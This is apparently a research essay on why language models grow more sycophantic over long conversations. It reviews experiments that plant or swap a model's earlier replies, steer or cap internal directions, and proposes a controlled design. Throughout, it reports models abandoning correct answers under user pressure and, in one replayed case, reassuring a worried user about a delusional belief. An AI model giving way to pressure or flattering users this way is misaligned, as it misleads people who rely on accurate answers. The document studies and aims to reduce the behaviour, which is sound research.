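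Filtering the notes works better, but like deleting a whole conversation, it removes the user's influence mostly by removing the information. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, report a median sycophancy failure rate of about 97% across 18 models with stored memories in the prompt. This rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, because they searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a model as failing if any one of three replies was sycophantic. When the software passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, the average sycophancy failure rate fell from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that required a memory rose from 20% to 97%.

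A short note from Mem0 with no argument in it produced far more sycophancy than the transcript of the argument it came from. We would expect this if the note acted as a cue, and it fits the large effect of the memory profiles that Jain and colleagues made from students' chats. It counts against the idea that a model needs a long exchange in its context before it becomes sycophantic.

But memory could also extend the loop beyond a single chat. Suppose the model agrees with a note about the user's belief, the user becomes more confident, and the software stores a stronger version of the note. The belief would then grow from one chat to the next, even though each chat was short and seemed to start fresh. *Recalling Too Well* can't show whether this happens, because each test had one past conversation and one new question. Researchers would need to run a series of chats with memory on and compare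 it with a series where they restore the original note before each chat.

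## Replacing the model's own earlier answers

Deleting part of an argument usually removes both the user's messages and the model's replies, so Shnaidman couldn't tell which had made the wrong answer persist. Live conversations have the same problem. In *FIGS*, the clearest failures came late, when the user had applied the most pressure and the model had written the most text.

A feedback loop requires the model's outputs to influence its later outputs. Researchers can test this by keeping every user message the same and changing only the model's earlier replies. If the final answer doesn't depend on what those replies contained, the self-copying version of the loop-driven account is wrong. The replies could still affect later answers through the user's reactions, but the comparison between live conversation and replay tests for this.

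### Showing and hiding the first answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second prompt showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The prompt also included advice attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer on any question.

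The table shows how often Gemma's final answer differed from its first one, averaged over all kinds of advice except in the second row.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Real cities, opposing advice only | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Invented cities, with all latitudes given in the prompt | 33.2% | 17.2% |
| Real cities, first answer credited to another model | 31.3% | 33.2% |

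The visible answer contained no new information about geography for Gemma, since the same weights had just produced it. Yet when the adviser disagreed, showing Gemma the answer cut the odds of a change by a factor of almost nine. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when those answers were visible.

The last two rows help explain why. The effect was about as large for invented cities, where all the relevant information was in the context, which suggests that it isn't just a matter of text in the context outweighing knowledge stored in the weights. The effect disappeared when the prompt credited the first answer to another model. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency. "Drive" may not be the right word, but an answer has more influence when the transcript presents it as the model's own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*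 (2026) found something similar in six open models, which were up to 26% more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when the same answer came from a user.

Many of Gemma's changes weren't sycophantic, because it is reasonable to consider advice from an adviser with 90% accuracy. But Gemma overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule would justify, while supporting advice changed it 1.1 times as much.

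### Before and after a concession

These results complicate the loop-driven account. When the model has correctly given the length of the Rhine as 1,230 kilometres, that answer stays in the context and should help it resist the user's objections. Self-influence therefore works against sycophancy at first, but once the model has conceded, the same tendency could make it keep giving the wrong answer.

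The evidence for the second half is thinner. Kumaran and colleagues also asked which of two numbers was even, a question Gemma can answer perfectly, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't blindly copying, but the error still survived in about a quarter of cases. (Some of those cases may owe more to the advice than to the planted answer.)

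In *The Cost of Conversation*, Suresh, Sonale and colleagues (2026) planted answers without any pressure from the user. In most of their questions, a model had to work out which object or moment in a video the user had in mind. The user gave one true clue per turn, and the video stayed in the context. The table gives the accuracy of the final answer for three of the six models.

| Earlier replies | Qwen3-VL-8B | Kimi-VL-A3B | GPT-4.1 |
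|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 44.6% | 20.8% | 48.2% |
| Deleted | 50.8% | 27.1% | 53.8% |
| "Noted." | 47.1% | 7.9% | 55.1% |
| A wrong answer | 15.7% | 8.9% | 46.0% |
| The correct answer | 92.7% | 76.9% | 59.1% |

A wrong guess in the model's own turn was very damaging in Qwen, even though the later clues and the video contradicted it. GPT-4.1 was much less affected. The models' real replies also did some harm, presumably because many were guesses made before all the clues had arrived.

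If self-influence can work in both directions, comparing claims made before and after the model's first answer will give mixed results. Ping and colleagues found more agreement with false medical claims after the model had answered. Islam and colleagues found that waiting until the model had answered reduced sycophantic reasoning on most of their image datasets but increased it on questions about pathology images. An average effect near zero could therefore be the result of large effects in opposite directions.

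### Removing replies from longer conversations

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* found self-influence in about 14% of turns in ordinary chats. The researchers used a language model to flag errors and style that GPT-5.2 carried over from earlier replies. In one example, a user asked for code to plot data with one method, then asked for another method. The model carried over a setting that belonged only to the first method, which introduced a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the new code was correct.

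They then reran the flagged cases in the three most common categories, replacing every earlier reply with a Wikipedia passage or random code of the same length. All 96 problems disappeared. This shows that the length of the history wasn't the cause, but the test was easy to pass because the checker flagged material carried over from earlier replies, and the filler contained nothing relevant to carry over. Rerunning the same cases with the original replies would have shown how many problems disappear by chance.

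Li, Li and colleagues (2026) included that control in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*. They took conversations in which a user reveals the requirements of a task bit by bit, kept the user's messages, and replaced all the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." Across five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577. But on tasks with a pass or fail result, 303 of 595 failures became successes and 195 of 1,329 successes became failures. All five models improved at function calls, but four got worse at writing code, perhaps because their earlier code had been useful.

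They also replaced one reply at a time and had the model rewrite all the later ones. For Qwen3-14B, they compared 219 replacements with reruns that kept the original reply. The replacement improved the score in 57 cases, lowered it in 35 and made no difference in 127. The reruns were needed because results varied even when the software always chose the most likely token. In a separate check, only 43 of 60 replacements had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

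This is the closest existing template for an experiment on sycophancy, but the users in these tasks weren't arguing with the model. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) describes giving new models real conversations in which older Claude models had been sycophantic, and presenting the older models' replies as the new models' own. Anthropic says this makes it harder for Claude to change direction, because Claude tries to stay consistent within a conversation. That may well be true, but the test didn't include the same conversations with franker replies, so it can't show how much the earlier sycophancy mattered.

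### The same answer with and without pressure

SycoLens instead keeps the model's earlier answer fixed and changes what the user says. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google a question, an answer already in the model's turn, and a request to answer again. One version added a line of pressure before the request, and the control was identical except for that line. The line's effect is the difference between the two versions in how often the models changed their answers. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays, mostly on short moral dilemmas.

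Some of the lines stated the opposite opinion, such as "I'm certain this was wrong." Others only disputed the answer, such as "I don't think your answer is right." The models that gave way most to one kind weren't the ones that gave way most to the other, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opinion raised GPT-5 mini's flip rate by 38 percentage points and a mild dispute raised it by 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points. The effects were also about 40 points larger on questions where a model's own answers varied from run to run than on questions where they all agreed. (A moral dilemma may have no correct answer, so "flip" here just means a changed verdict.)

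One line of pressure often changed the model's answer when its earlier words were held constant. This fits the representation-driven account, as does Chen and colleagues' finding that mostly the same attention heads carry the user's opinion before and after the model has answered.

But Huang and Zhang also varied the earlier answer, and its wording mattered. In tests without pressure, they took questions where a model gave both verdicts in different runs and planted the less common one in the transcript. The models would have contradicted that verdict 79% of the time if it had not been there. They contradicted it about 42% of the time when it appeared alone, and about 31% of the time when it came with a written rationale. Under pressure, a rationale for the model's *usual* verdict reduced the effect of a confident opinion by only 3 points more than the bare verdict did.

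Showing full working had a larger effect in a set of 21 arithmetic problems with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Pressure made the model abandon correct answers more often, by 17 to 32 percentage points when the transcript gave only the result and by 4 to 6 points when it showed every step. When the working contained a corrupted step that led to a wrong answer, the model was also less likely to abandon that answer when the user disputed it. This is good evidence that a model's earlier text can make it hold to either a right or a wrong answer, although the effect on correct answers was unclear on a fresh set of problems.

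SycoLens stops after a single challenge, so it can't show whether a partial concession makes the next one more likely.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would use the same user messages over several turns and change only the model's earlier replies. There would be four kinds of history:

- the model's own concessions
- the model's own refusals to concede
- another model's concessions
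- neutral text that takes no position.

The concessions should be partial, because if the model has already said 1,320 kilometres, repeating it after the final objection isn't a new flip. If the earlier reply keeps the figure of 1,230 but adds that sources differ, the model can still flip. Each history should also have a version without the final objection, as in SycoLens, to check whether the concessions change the answer by themselves.

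Researchers can sample the model's own replies instead of writing them. They can run the same context many times and sort the replies into concessions and refusals, since random token sampling will produce both. Chance then decides which reply follows a given context, as in a randomized trial. Researchers have to compare replies to the same question, because otherwise the concessions would come mostly from questions where the model was already likely to concede.

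Below, v is a sycophancy direction chosen beforehand, and the flip risk is the risk after the final objection.

| Earlier replies | Loop-driven (self-copying) | Representation-driven | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own concessions | Highest flip risk | About the same in all four rows | Highest flip risk and strength along v |
| Another model's concessions | High, but perhaps lower than with its own | About the same | Flip risk follows the strength along v |
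| Neutral text | Intermediate flip risk | About the same | Intermediate on both |
| Own refusals | Lowest flip risk | About the same | Lowest on both |

The other two versions of the loop-driven account make different predictions. If the user's objections simply add up, the flip risk will be about the same in all four rows but higher than for the same objection at the first turn. Under the approval version, the order might reverse, because a context in which the user met every refusal with irritation could make the model more likely to concede.

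The model sees only text, so a concession written by another model can have a different effect only if its wording differs. Using another model's concessions would show whether the content of a concession is enough or whether it also has to resemble the model's usual writing.

If the flip risk were 30% after concessions and 20% after refusals, researchers would need about 290 conversations of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also need a model that sometimes concedes. GPT-6 Astra changed its own first answer in only 2 of 24,000 SycoLens replays, so this experiment would probably detect no effect in that model, at least on those questions.

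### Transcripts that don't fit together

Swapping the model's replies can produce a conversation that makes no sense. For example, the user message "So you admit it's disputed" makes sense after the model concedes, but not after it refuses to. The user's messages therefore have to make sense after any of the replies, as "I still think it's 1,320" would.

The model may also treat a swapped reply as foreign. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, GPT-5.2 once apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier turns, which had been replaced with filler. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by planting replies that contradicted a model's stable preferences, for example between indie and blockbuster games. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 disowned the planted text in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where it was planted, and never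 disowned text it had written. With a planted earlier reply, it more often returned to its usual preference without identifying the reply as foreign, in 28% of cases.

Wang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models flagged the text, while a conflict with their preferences mainly affected whether they returned to their usual answer. SycoLens suggests that a model may return to its usual answer without detecting the replacement. When Huang and Zhang replayed one of a model's own less common verdicts, most models often returned to their usual one whatever the user said. A model could also abandon a planted concession because it tends to return to its usual answer, which would make self-influence look weaker than it is in a real argument.

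Using the model's own sampled replies avoids most of the problems with style. Another model's concessions are harder to match, partly because models concede on different questions. Huang and Cai found this even among models trained from the same base. Researchers should use only questions on which both models sometimes concede, and ask a separate copy of the tested model whether the replies look like its own. Rewriting the other model's replies in a style more familiar to the tested model might help, but the style of earlier replies can affect later ones. *CONFETTI* (2025) warns of this problem in tests that replay reference conversations.

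The neutral replacement text also needs checking. In the video experiment, replacing Kimi's earlier answers with "Noted." hurt its accuracy about as much as planting wrong answers did. Perhaps Kimi continued the pattern of very short replies. Testing several neutral replies, including some as long as the original answers, would show whether the results depend on which replacement is used.

A reasoning model's visible reply is only part of what it wrote. OpenAI's interface lets researchers send back GPT-6 Astra's encrypted reasoning along with its answer. On the six questions it was least sure of, GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in 8 of 360 pressured replays without that reasoning and in none with it. Those changes came from only three questions, so they may mean little. Still, researchers who swap in a different reply should include the reasoning that goes with it, because the hidden reasoning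 could otherwise contradict the visible text.

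## Suppressing a sycophancy direction while the conversation runs

Swapping the model's earlier replies can show whether its own words matter, but to learn how those words act inside the model, researchers have to intervene on the activations during a long argument. The mediated account predicts that the flip risk will rise if they leave the sycophancy direction alone and stay flat if they remove it. The loop-driven account predicts that the risk will rise either way.

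Most steering experiments on sycophancy stop after one or two exchanges, when all three accounts predict similar results. The experiment closest to a long test did not measure flips.

### Three copies of a model talking for 200 rounds

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* put three copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into a conversation with no topic, task or roles. The prompt described each copy as existing "in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". With their weights fixed, the copies spoke in random order for 200 rounds and reacted to each other's messages. The software fed earlier messages back into their contexts.

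Conversations like this tend to stay close to where they began. To measure this, the researchers used a separate model to turn each block of ten rounds into a vector, then calculated how far each block was from the first block of the same run and how far apart independent runs were. Sycophancy was an obvious possible cause, since speakers who keep agreeing have little reason to raise anything new.

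The researchers built a sycophancy direction from 2,000 survey questions, each with one answer that matched the user's stated views and one that didn't. They averaged the difference in activations between the two answers at layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and steered with a strength of −10. On 300 other questions, the model's average preference for the matching answer fell from 1.529 to 0.632 in log-probability, which the paper reports as a 58% reduction. The matching answer went from about 4.6 times as likely as the other answer to about 1.9 times.

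The conversations still narrowed under steering. Across three steered runs, variety within a run rose by 0.022 from an unsteered average of 0.144, and variety between runs rose by 0.010 from 0.214. Both changes were small and neither was statistically significant, but three runs per condition is very few. Based on the published standard errors, the 95% confidence interval for the within-run change is about −0.04 to 0.085, so steering could have increased variety within runs by more than half without the experiment reliably detecting it.

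This result is still relevant to the dispute because the researchers suppressed a sycophancy direction throughout, with the weights frozen and the loop closed. If that direction had been driving the convergence, weakening it this much should probably have had a visible effect.

Convergence in meaning is different from sycophancy. Two speakers can keep returning to the same few ideas without either deferring to the other, and a very agreeable speaker could follow a partner to new ideas. Four other models showed a similar levelling-off when a single copy talked to itself, with no partner to agree with. Sycophancy may have contributed little to the convergence, in which case steering against it was unlikely to help.

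The steering also left some preference for the matching answer, and subtracting a fixed amount can't remove whatever builds up along the direction later. Doubling the strength lowered the preference to 0.244 but made the model's replies brittle and contrary. Even at −10, when asked whether it agreed that 2+2=4, the model began with "No", then called the statement a fact that was "not open to disagreement". Buchan similarly found that steering the same model against sycophancy also reduced its agreement with true statements. The convergence appeared in ten models, but the researchers steered only this small one.

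The researchers suggest a different cause, which would fit the self-copying version of the loop-driven account. Some attention heads, called induction heads, find earlier places where the current token appeared and make whatever followed it more likely. The researchers examined 759 such events in the transcripts. In 61% of them, Llama's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common so far. In an argument about the Rhine, heads like these could bring back "sources differ" because the phrase is already in the context, without help from a sycophancy direction. The researchers didn't turn off the heads to see whether the convergence weakened, so the heads remain only a possible cause.

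### Drift along the Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied conversations between a model and a simulated user, a setting closer to the case at issue. Their direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how far a model is behaving like its usual assistant character. They had three open models play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, and recorded the average activation for each role. The axis is the average activation for normal behaviour minus the average over the roles. Kelkar and colleagues took their Skeptic and Judge vectors from the same collection of role vectors.

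The simulated users then talked to each model for up to 15 turns. The activations stayed near the assistant end of the axis in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away from it when the user was in emotional distress or wanted to discuss the model's own nature. The same thing happened with three different models playing the user.

So activation along an internal direction can change systematically over a conversation, which is one of the two links the mediated account depends on. But nobody has shown this for a sycophancy direction in a long factual argument.

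Lu and colleagues also found that the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. They conclude that the model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. If so, the axis behaves more like a component that responds to a cue than like something that accumulates over the conversation.

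I don't think the comparison can support that much. How far the model moves depends on the previous message as well as the latest one, and the regression contained only the latest, so it would have predicted the movement badly on almost any account. The simulated user also wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so a cue such as "You're still hedging" also contains some information about the earlier conversation.

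### Capping

To stop the drift, Lu and colleagues used activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the strength of the activation h along the axis v, and τ is a threshold. If the strength is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ. Otherwise, the second term is zero and the activation doesn't change. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the strengths in a large sample of replies, and capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

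Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous persona, without lowering its scores on four tests of ability. (Lu and colleagues chose the settings by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the figure is probably a little flattering.)

With a sycophancy direction, the concern is too much strength rather than too little, so the cap has to be a maximum:

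$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \max(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\ 0)$$

In the two-coordinate example from the first section, the strength along v was 2 at an early turn and 5 at a later one. With τ set to 2, the early activation doesn't change. The later one, (5, 2.5), becomes (3.2, 0.1), which has strength 2 along v.

A cap at the first-turn level therefore removes only what the conversation has added, so it tests the mediated account very directly. In the earlier example, where the flip risk starts at 12% and climbs, the mediated account predicts that the risk will stay at 12% under the cap. If the growth bypasses v, the risk will climb as before. Ablation also lowers the starting point, so researchers have to compare the slopes of two curves that start in different places. Capping mostly avoids this problem. Lu and colleagues didn't try capping on a sycophancy direction.

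### Replaying a conversation with the cap on

Lu and colleagues replayed several troubling conversations with the Assistant Axis capped, sending the same user messages. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was developing a mind of its own and mentioned that family members were worried. Without the cap, Qwen told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality." With it, the model hedged about its consciousness and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Lu and colleagues describe the original replies as sycophantically reinforcing the user's beliefs.

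Each case study is a single conversation, and the researchers used the case studies to check their choice of settings. They are good illustrations, but they can't show how often the result occurs.

A replay also can't show how a live user would have responded to the capped model. The later messages came from someone whom Qwen had already called a pioneer. If Qwen had hedged from the start, that person might have calmed down, argued harder or closed the window. The replay would understate the benefit of capping if the user would have calmed down, and overstate it if the user would have pushed harder. It can still compare the model's behaviour with and without capping in response to the same user messages. To measure the effect on the whole loop, researchers would need a second set of conversations in which a simulated user reacts to the capped model.

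Another problem would remain even if the user's messages were perfectly natural. The cap was on from the first reply, so by the tenth turn the context held nine measured replies instead of nine effusive ones. The tenth reply may have been sensible because the cap was acting at that moment, or because the model was continuing in the tone of its earlier replies.

### When the direction itself changes

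Before trying to separate those two effects, researchers have to know that the direction still represents what it did at the start of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering Gemma 3 along one direction had the opposite of its usual effect after a long role-play about chakras. Their other results suggest why a routine check might miss this reversal.

They found a direction for factuality using general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. After the role-play, Gemma still answered 95% of the general questions correctly, and the direction still separated true answers from false ones. On questions about chakras, accuracy fell from 77.8% to zero, and the direction labelled the false answers as true. Testing the direction only on general questions would have missed this failure, so the check has to include questions on the subject of the argument.

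The change could also be quick. In a scripted debate between two AI systems about whether they were conscious, Gemma's representations of the answers swung back and forth with each change of speaker. After the chakra conversation, one exchange in which the assistant criticized its own replies moved the representations partway back. Science-fiction stories, including one about a language model becoming conscious, had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the representations follow the role that the transcript gives the assistant. If so, a sycophancy direction might shift in a transcript where the assistant keeps conceding.

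The effect was clear in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 but barely visible in the 4-billion one, so a direction that is stable in a small model may not be stable in a larger one. The researchers measured factuality after the answer had appeared, so the measurements can't show that the direction caused the answer.

Steering can become less reliable over a conversation even when the direction still represents the same concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts for 20 turns, at strengths chosen on the first turn. With the best method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the share that both expressed it and were fluent fell from 93% to 80%. In a sycophancy experiment, a judge might mistake a garbled reply for one in which the model held its position.

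Researchers therefore need to check at several points, perhaps turns 1, 3, 5 and 7, that v still predicts flips and still steers the model as expected. At each point, they can run these tests on copies of the conversation so that the original isn't disturbed.

If v fails, researchers can extract a new direction from conversations at that turn, but success with the new direction supports a weaker claim. If ablating the turn-7 direction prevents flips and ablating the original doesn't, some internal direction matters at turn 7, but it may not be the component that, on the representation-driven account, was there before the conversation. It would be best to report results for both directions, along with their cosine similarity.

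Extracting new directions also brings back the risk of overfitting, because few conversations may reach turn 7 without a flip. Aamir and Adil found a convincing but spurious direction in a pilot with 52 conversations. It scored between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer, which is a warning sign because a real signal would probably be stronger in some layers than in others. Each new direction would need the same cross-validation and shuffled-label checks as the first.

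### Crossing the history with the final answer

Researchers can separate the effect of the text already written from the effect of the activation at the moment of answering by varying the two independently. They generate one set of conversation histories with v intact and another with v suppressed, keeping the user's messages the same throughout so that the two sets differ only in the model's replies. They then generate the final answer to each history twice, once with v intact and once with v suppressed.

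These invented figures show the share of wrong final answers in two models.

| Model's earlier replies | Final answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written with v intact | v intact | 60% | 60% |
| Written with v intact | v suppressed | 55% | 20% |
| Written with v suppressed | v intact | 20% | 55% |
| Written with v suppressed | v suppressed | 15% | 15% |

Researchers running an ordinary ablation experiment would compare only the first and last rows. They would see a fall from 60% to 15% in both models and would probably conclude that v was causing the flips as they happened.

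That would be wrong for model A. Suppressing v during the final answer lowers the rate by only 5 points, while suppressing it during the earlier replies lowers the rate by 40. The direction made the model hedge and concede early on, and the resulting text then caused most of the sycophancy in the final answer, so an intervention that began at turn 6 would come too late. This is the self-copying version of the loop, started by an internal direction.

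In model B, the earlier replies hardly matter. Even after a history of concessions, suppressing v at the end brings the rate down to 20%. This could fit either the representation-driven or the mediated account, so researchers would have to repeat the design after one, three and five objections to tell them apart. If the rate with v intact is already 60% after the first objection, there is no growth for the loop to explain. If it starts at 20% and climbs, something in the conversation is raising the activity along v. The cause is more likely to be the user's accumulated objections than the model's own words, since the objections appear in every history.

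Telling the two models apart would take few conversations. The second and third rows differ by 35 points, so about 30 conversations per row would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a 5-point effect, such as the drop from 60% to 55%, with the same probability would take about 1,530 per row. The two 5-point drops in model A are unequal in log-odds (0.20 and 0.35), so any claim that the effects interact would depend on the scale.

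The outcome should be the share of wrong final answers rather than new flips, because the model will already have flipped in some of the histories written with v intact.

### Why the history has to be plain text

Caching could ruin this design. To avoid recomputing the whole context for each new token, the software stores intermediate results for every earlier token, and attention heads read from this cache. If researchers suppress v while the model writes the history and then only switch the suppression off, the cache will still contain the altered results, which will affect the supposedly intact final answer.

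Altering cached results can affect the text a model generates afterward. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) changes the cached results once, after the model has read the prompt, and this steers the whole reply. *VERS* (2026) steered a reasoning model against expressing doubt by adding a vector at about 36 paragraph breaks in each answer, and notes that each altered state stays in the cache, where every later token reads it. The steering removed at least 99% of detected doubt at every position up to the 50th paragraph.

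Within a single pass through the layers, an added vector seems to have a much less lasting effect. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases, this eliminated the effect unless the subtraction came late in the network, so the model had not quickly converted the vector into some other lasting change. An intervention can affect later passes only if it changes the cache or the text.

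*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows how little text that may take. When steered at only the last token of the prompt, the model wrote "Sorry" and then refused the request without further steering. Both the word itself and the altered activation, which was still in the cache, could have sustained the refusal, and the example can't show how much each contributed.

To address this, researchers can save each history as plain text, clear the cache, and have the model reread the history under the condition chosen for the final answer. In the suppressed condition, they should ablate the sycophancy direction v at every token and layer, both while the model rereads the history and while it writes its answer, because later layers could otherwise recover the same information from earlier tokens. "Present activation" in this design therefore includes activation during the rereading as well as during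 the answer.

### Controls

The experiment needs a control direction. In steering, a random vector of the same length works well, and *VERS* used one to show that adding vectors at paragraph breaks didn't change the model by itself. A random direction works less well for ablation. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 coordinates, so its component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length. Removing so little would probably do nothing, which would make ablating the sycophancy direction look more specific than it is. A fairer control would ablate an unrelated direction that is about as strong in the same conversations, such as one for formality.

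The opposite control is to ablate a direction already known to work. In Llama-3.3-70B, this could be the direction for clarifying questions, which Jalal-Kamali ablated successfully. If ablating it at turn 7 no longer reduces clarifying questions, a null result for sycophancy at that turn may only mean that ablation doesn't work well in long contexts. Aamir and Adil's positive control tested whether their method could find a direction, not whether removing one would change behaviour, so it can't serve this purpose. They also make the useful suggestion of ablating a direction that has failed validation and checking that nothing happens.

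Researchers also need to ask ordinary questions at the same turns, with no objection from the user, to check that the model can still answer them. In Buchan's tests, more than 88% of replies were still usable at a steering strength of 2, but fewer than 68% were at a strength of 4.

Finally, suppressing the direction must not stop the model from changing its answer for good reasons. The two-turn test in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) is a good template. After the model's first answer, the user adds pressure, new information or both, and then asks again. In another condition, the pressure supports the answer the model has already given. In the final turn about the Rhine, "It's definitely 1,320" would be pressure, and a passage from a reliable encyclopedia would be information. The suppressed model should resist the pressure but still use the information. The model's first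 answer should be wrong on some questions, so that changing it is correct.

### What a failed ablation can mean

The loop-driven account predicts that the flip risk will climb just as before if researchers suppress v throughout the conversation, but several mistakes would produce the same curve.

| What else the researchers find | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Ablation doesn't lower the flip risk at turn 1 either | v is the wrong direction, or they ablated it in the wrong place |
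| v has some strength again at later layers | The ablation leaks |
| Ablation works at turn 1, but v no longer predicts flips at turn 7 | v has changed its meaning |
| v still predicts flips, and ablating a few more directions stops the rise | v is only part of the component |
| None of these | The growth bypasses v |

The first row describes a serious possibility. Genadi and colleagues could detect sycophancy in several parts of a model but changed it most by steering the attention heads. A direction in the residual stream might therefore predict flips very well even if removing it does little to prevent them.

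It is harder to rule out that the direction is incomplete. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy with vectors nearly perpendicular to the one built for that purpose, so suppressing a single direction may leave much of the behaviour untouched. The relevant state may not be a direction. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) trains a small network to compress a model's activations into 128 numbers, chosen so that the current numbers predict the next ones. On a multi-turn dataset, these numbers predicted sycophancy early in a reply. If sycophancy depends on a state like this, a single direction might capture only a small part of it.

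If ablating one direction doesn't stop the flips, researchers can always ablate another. Removing enough directions would eventually stop them, if only because the model could no longer follow the conversation. Researchers should therefore fix the number of directions in advance and require the model to pass the controls for accuracy and warranted updating with all of them removed. If the risk of a flip still climbs, that is strong evidence against the representation-driven and mediated accounts for that model and that kind of argument.
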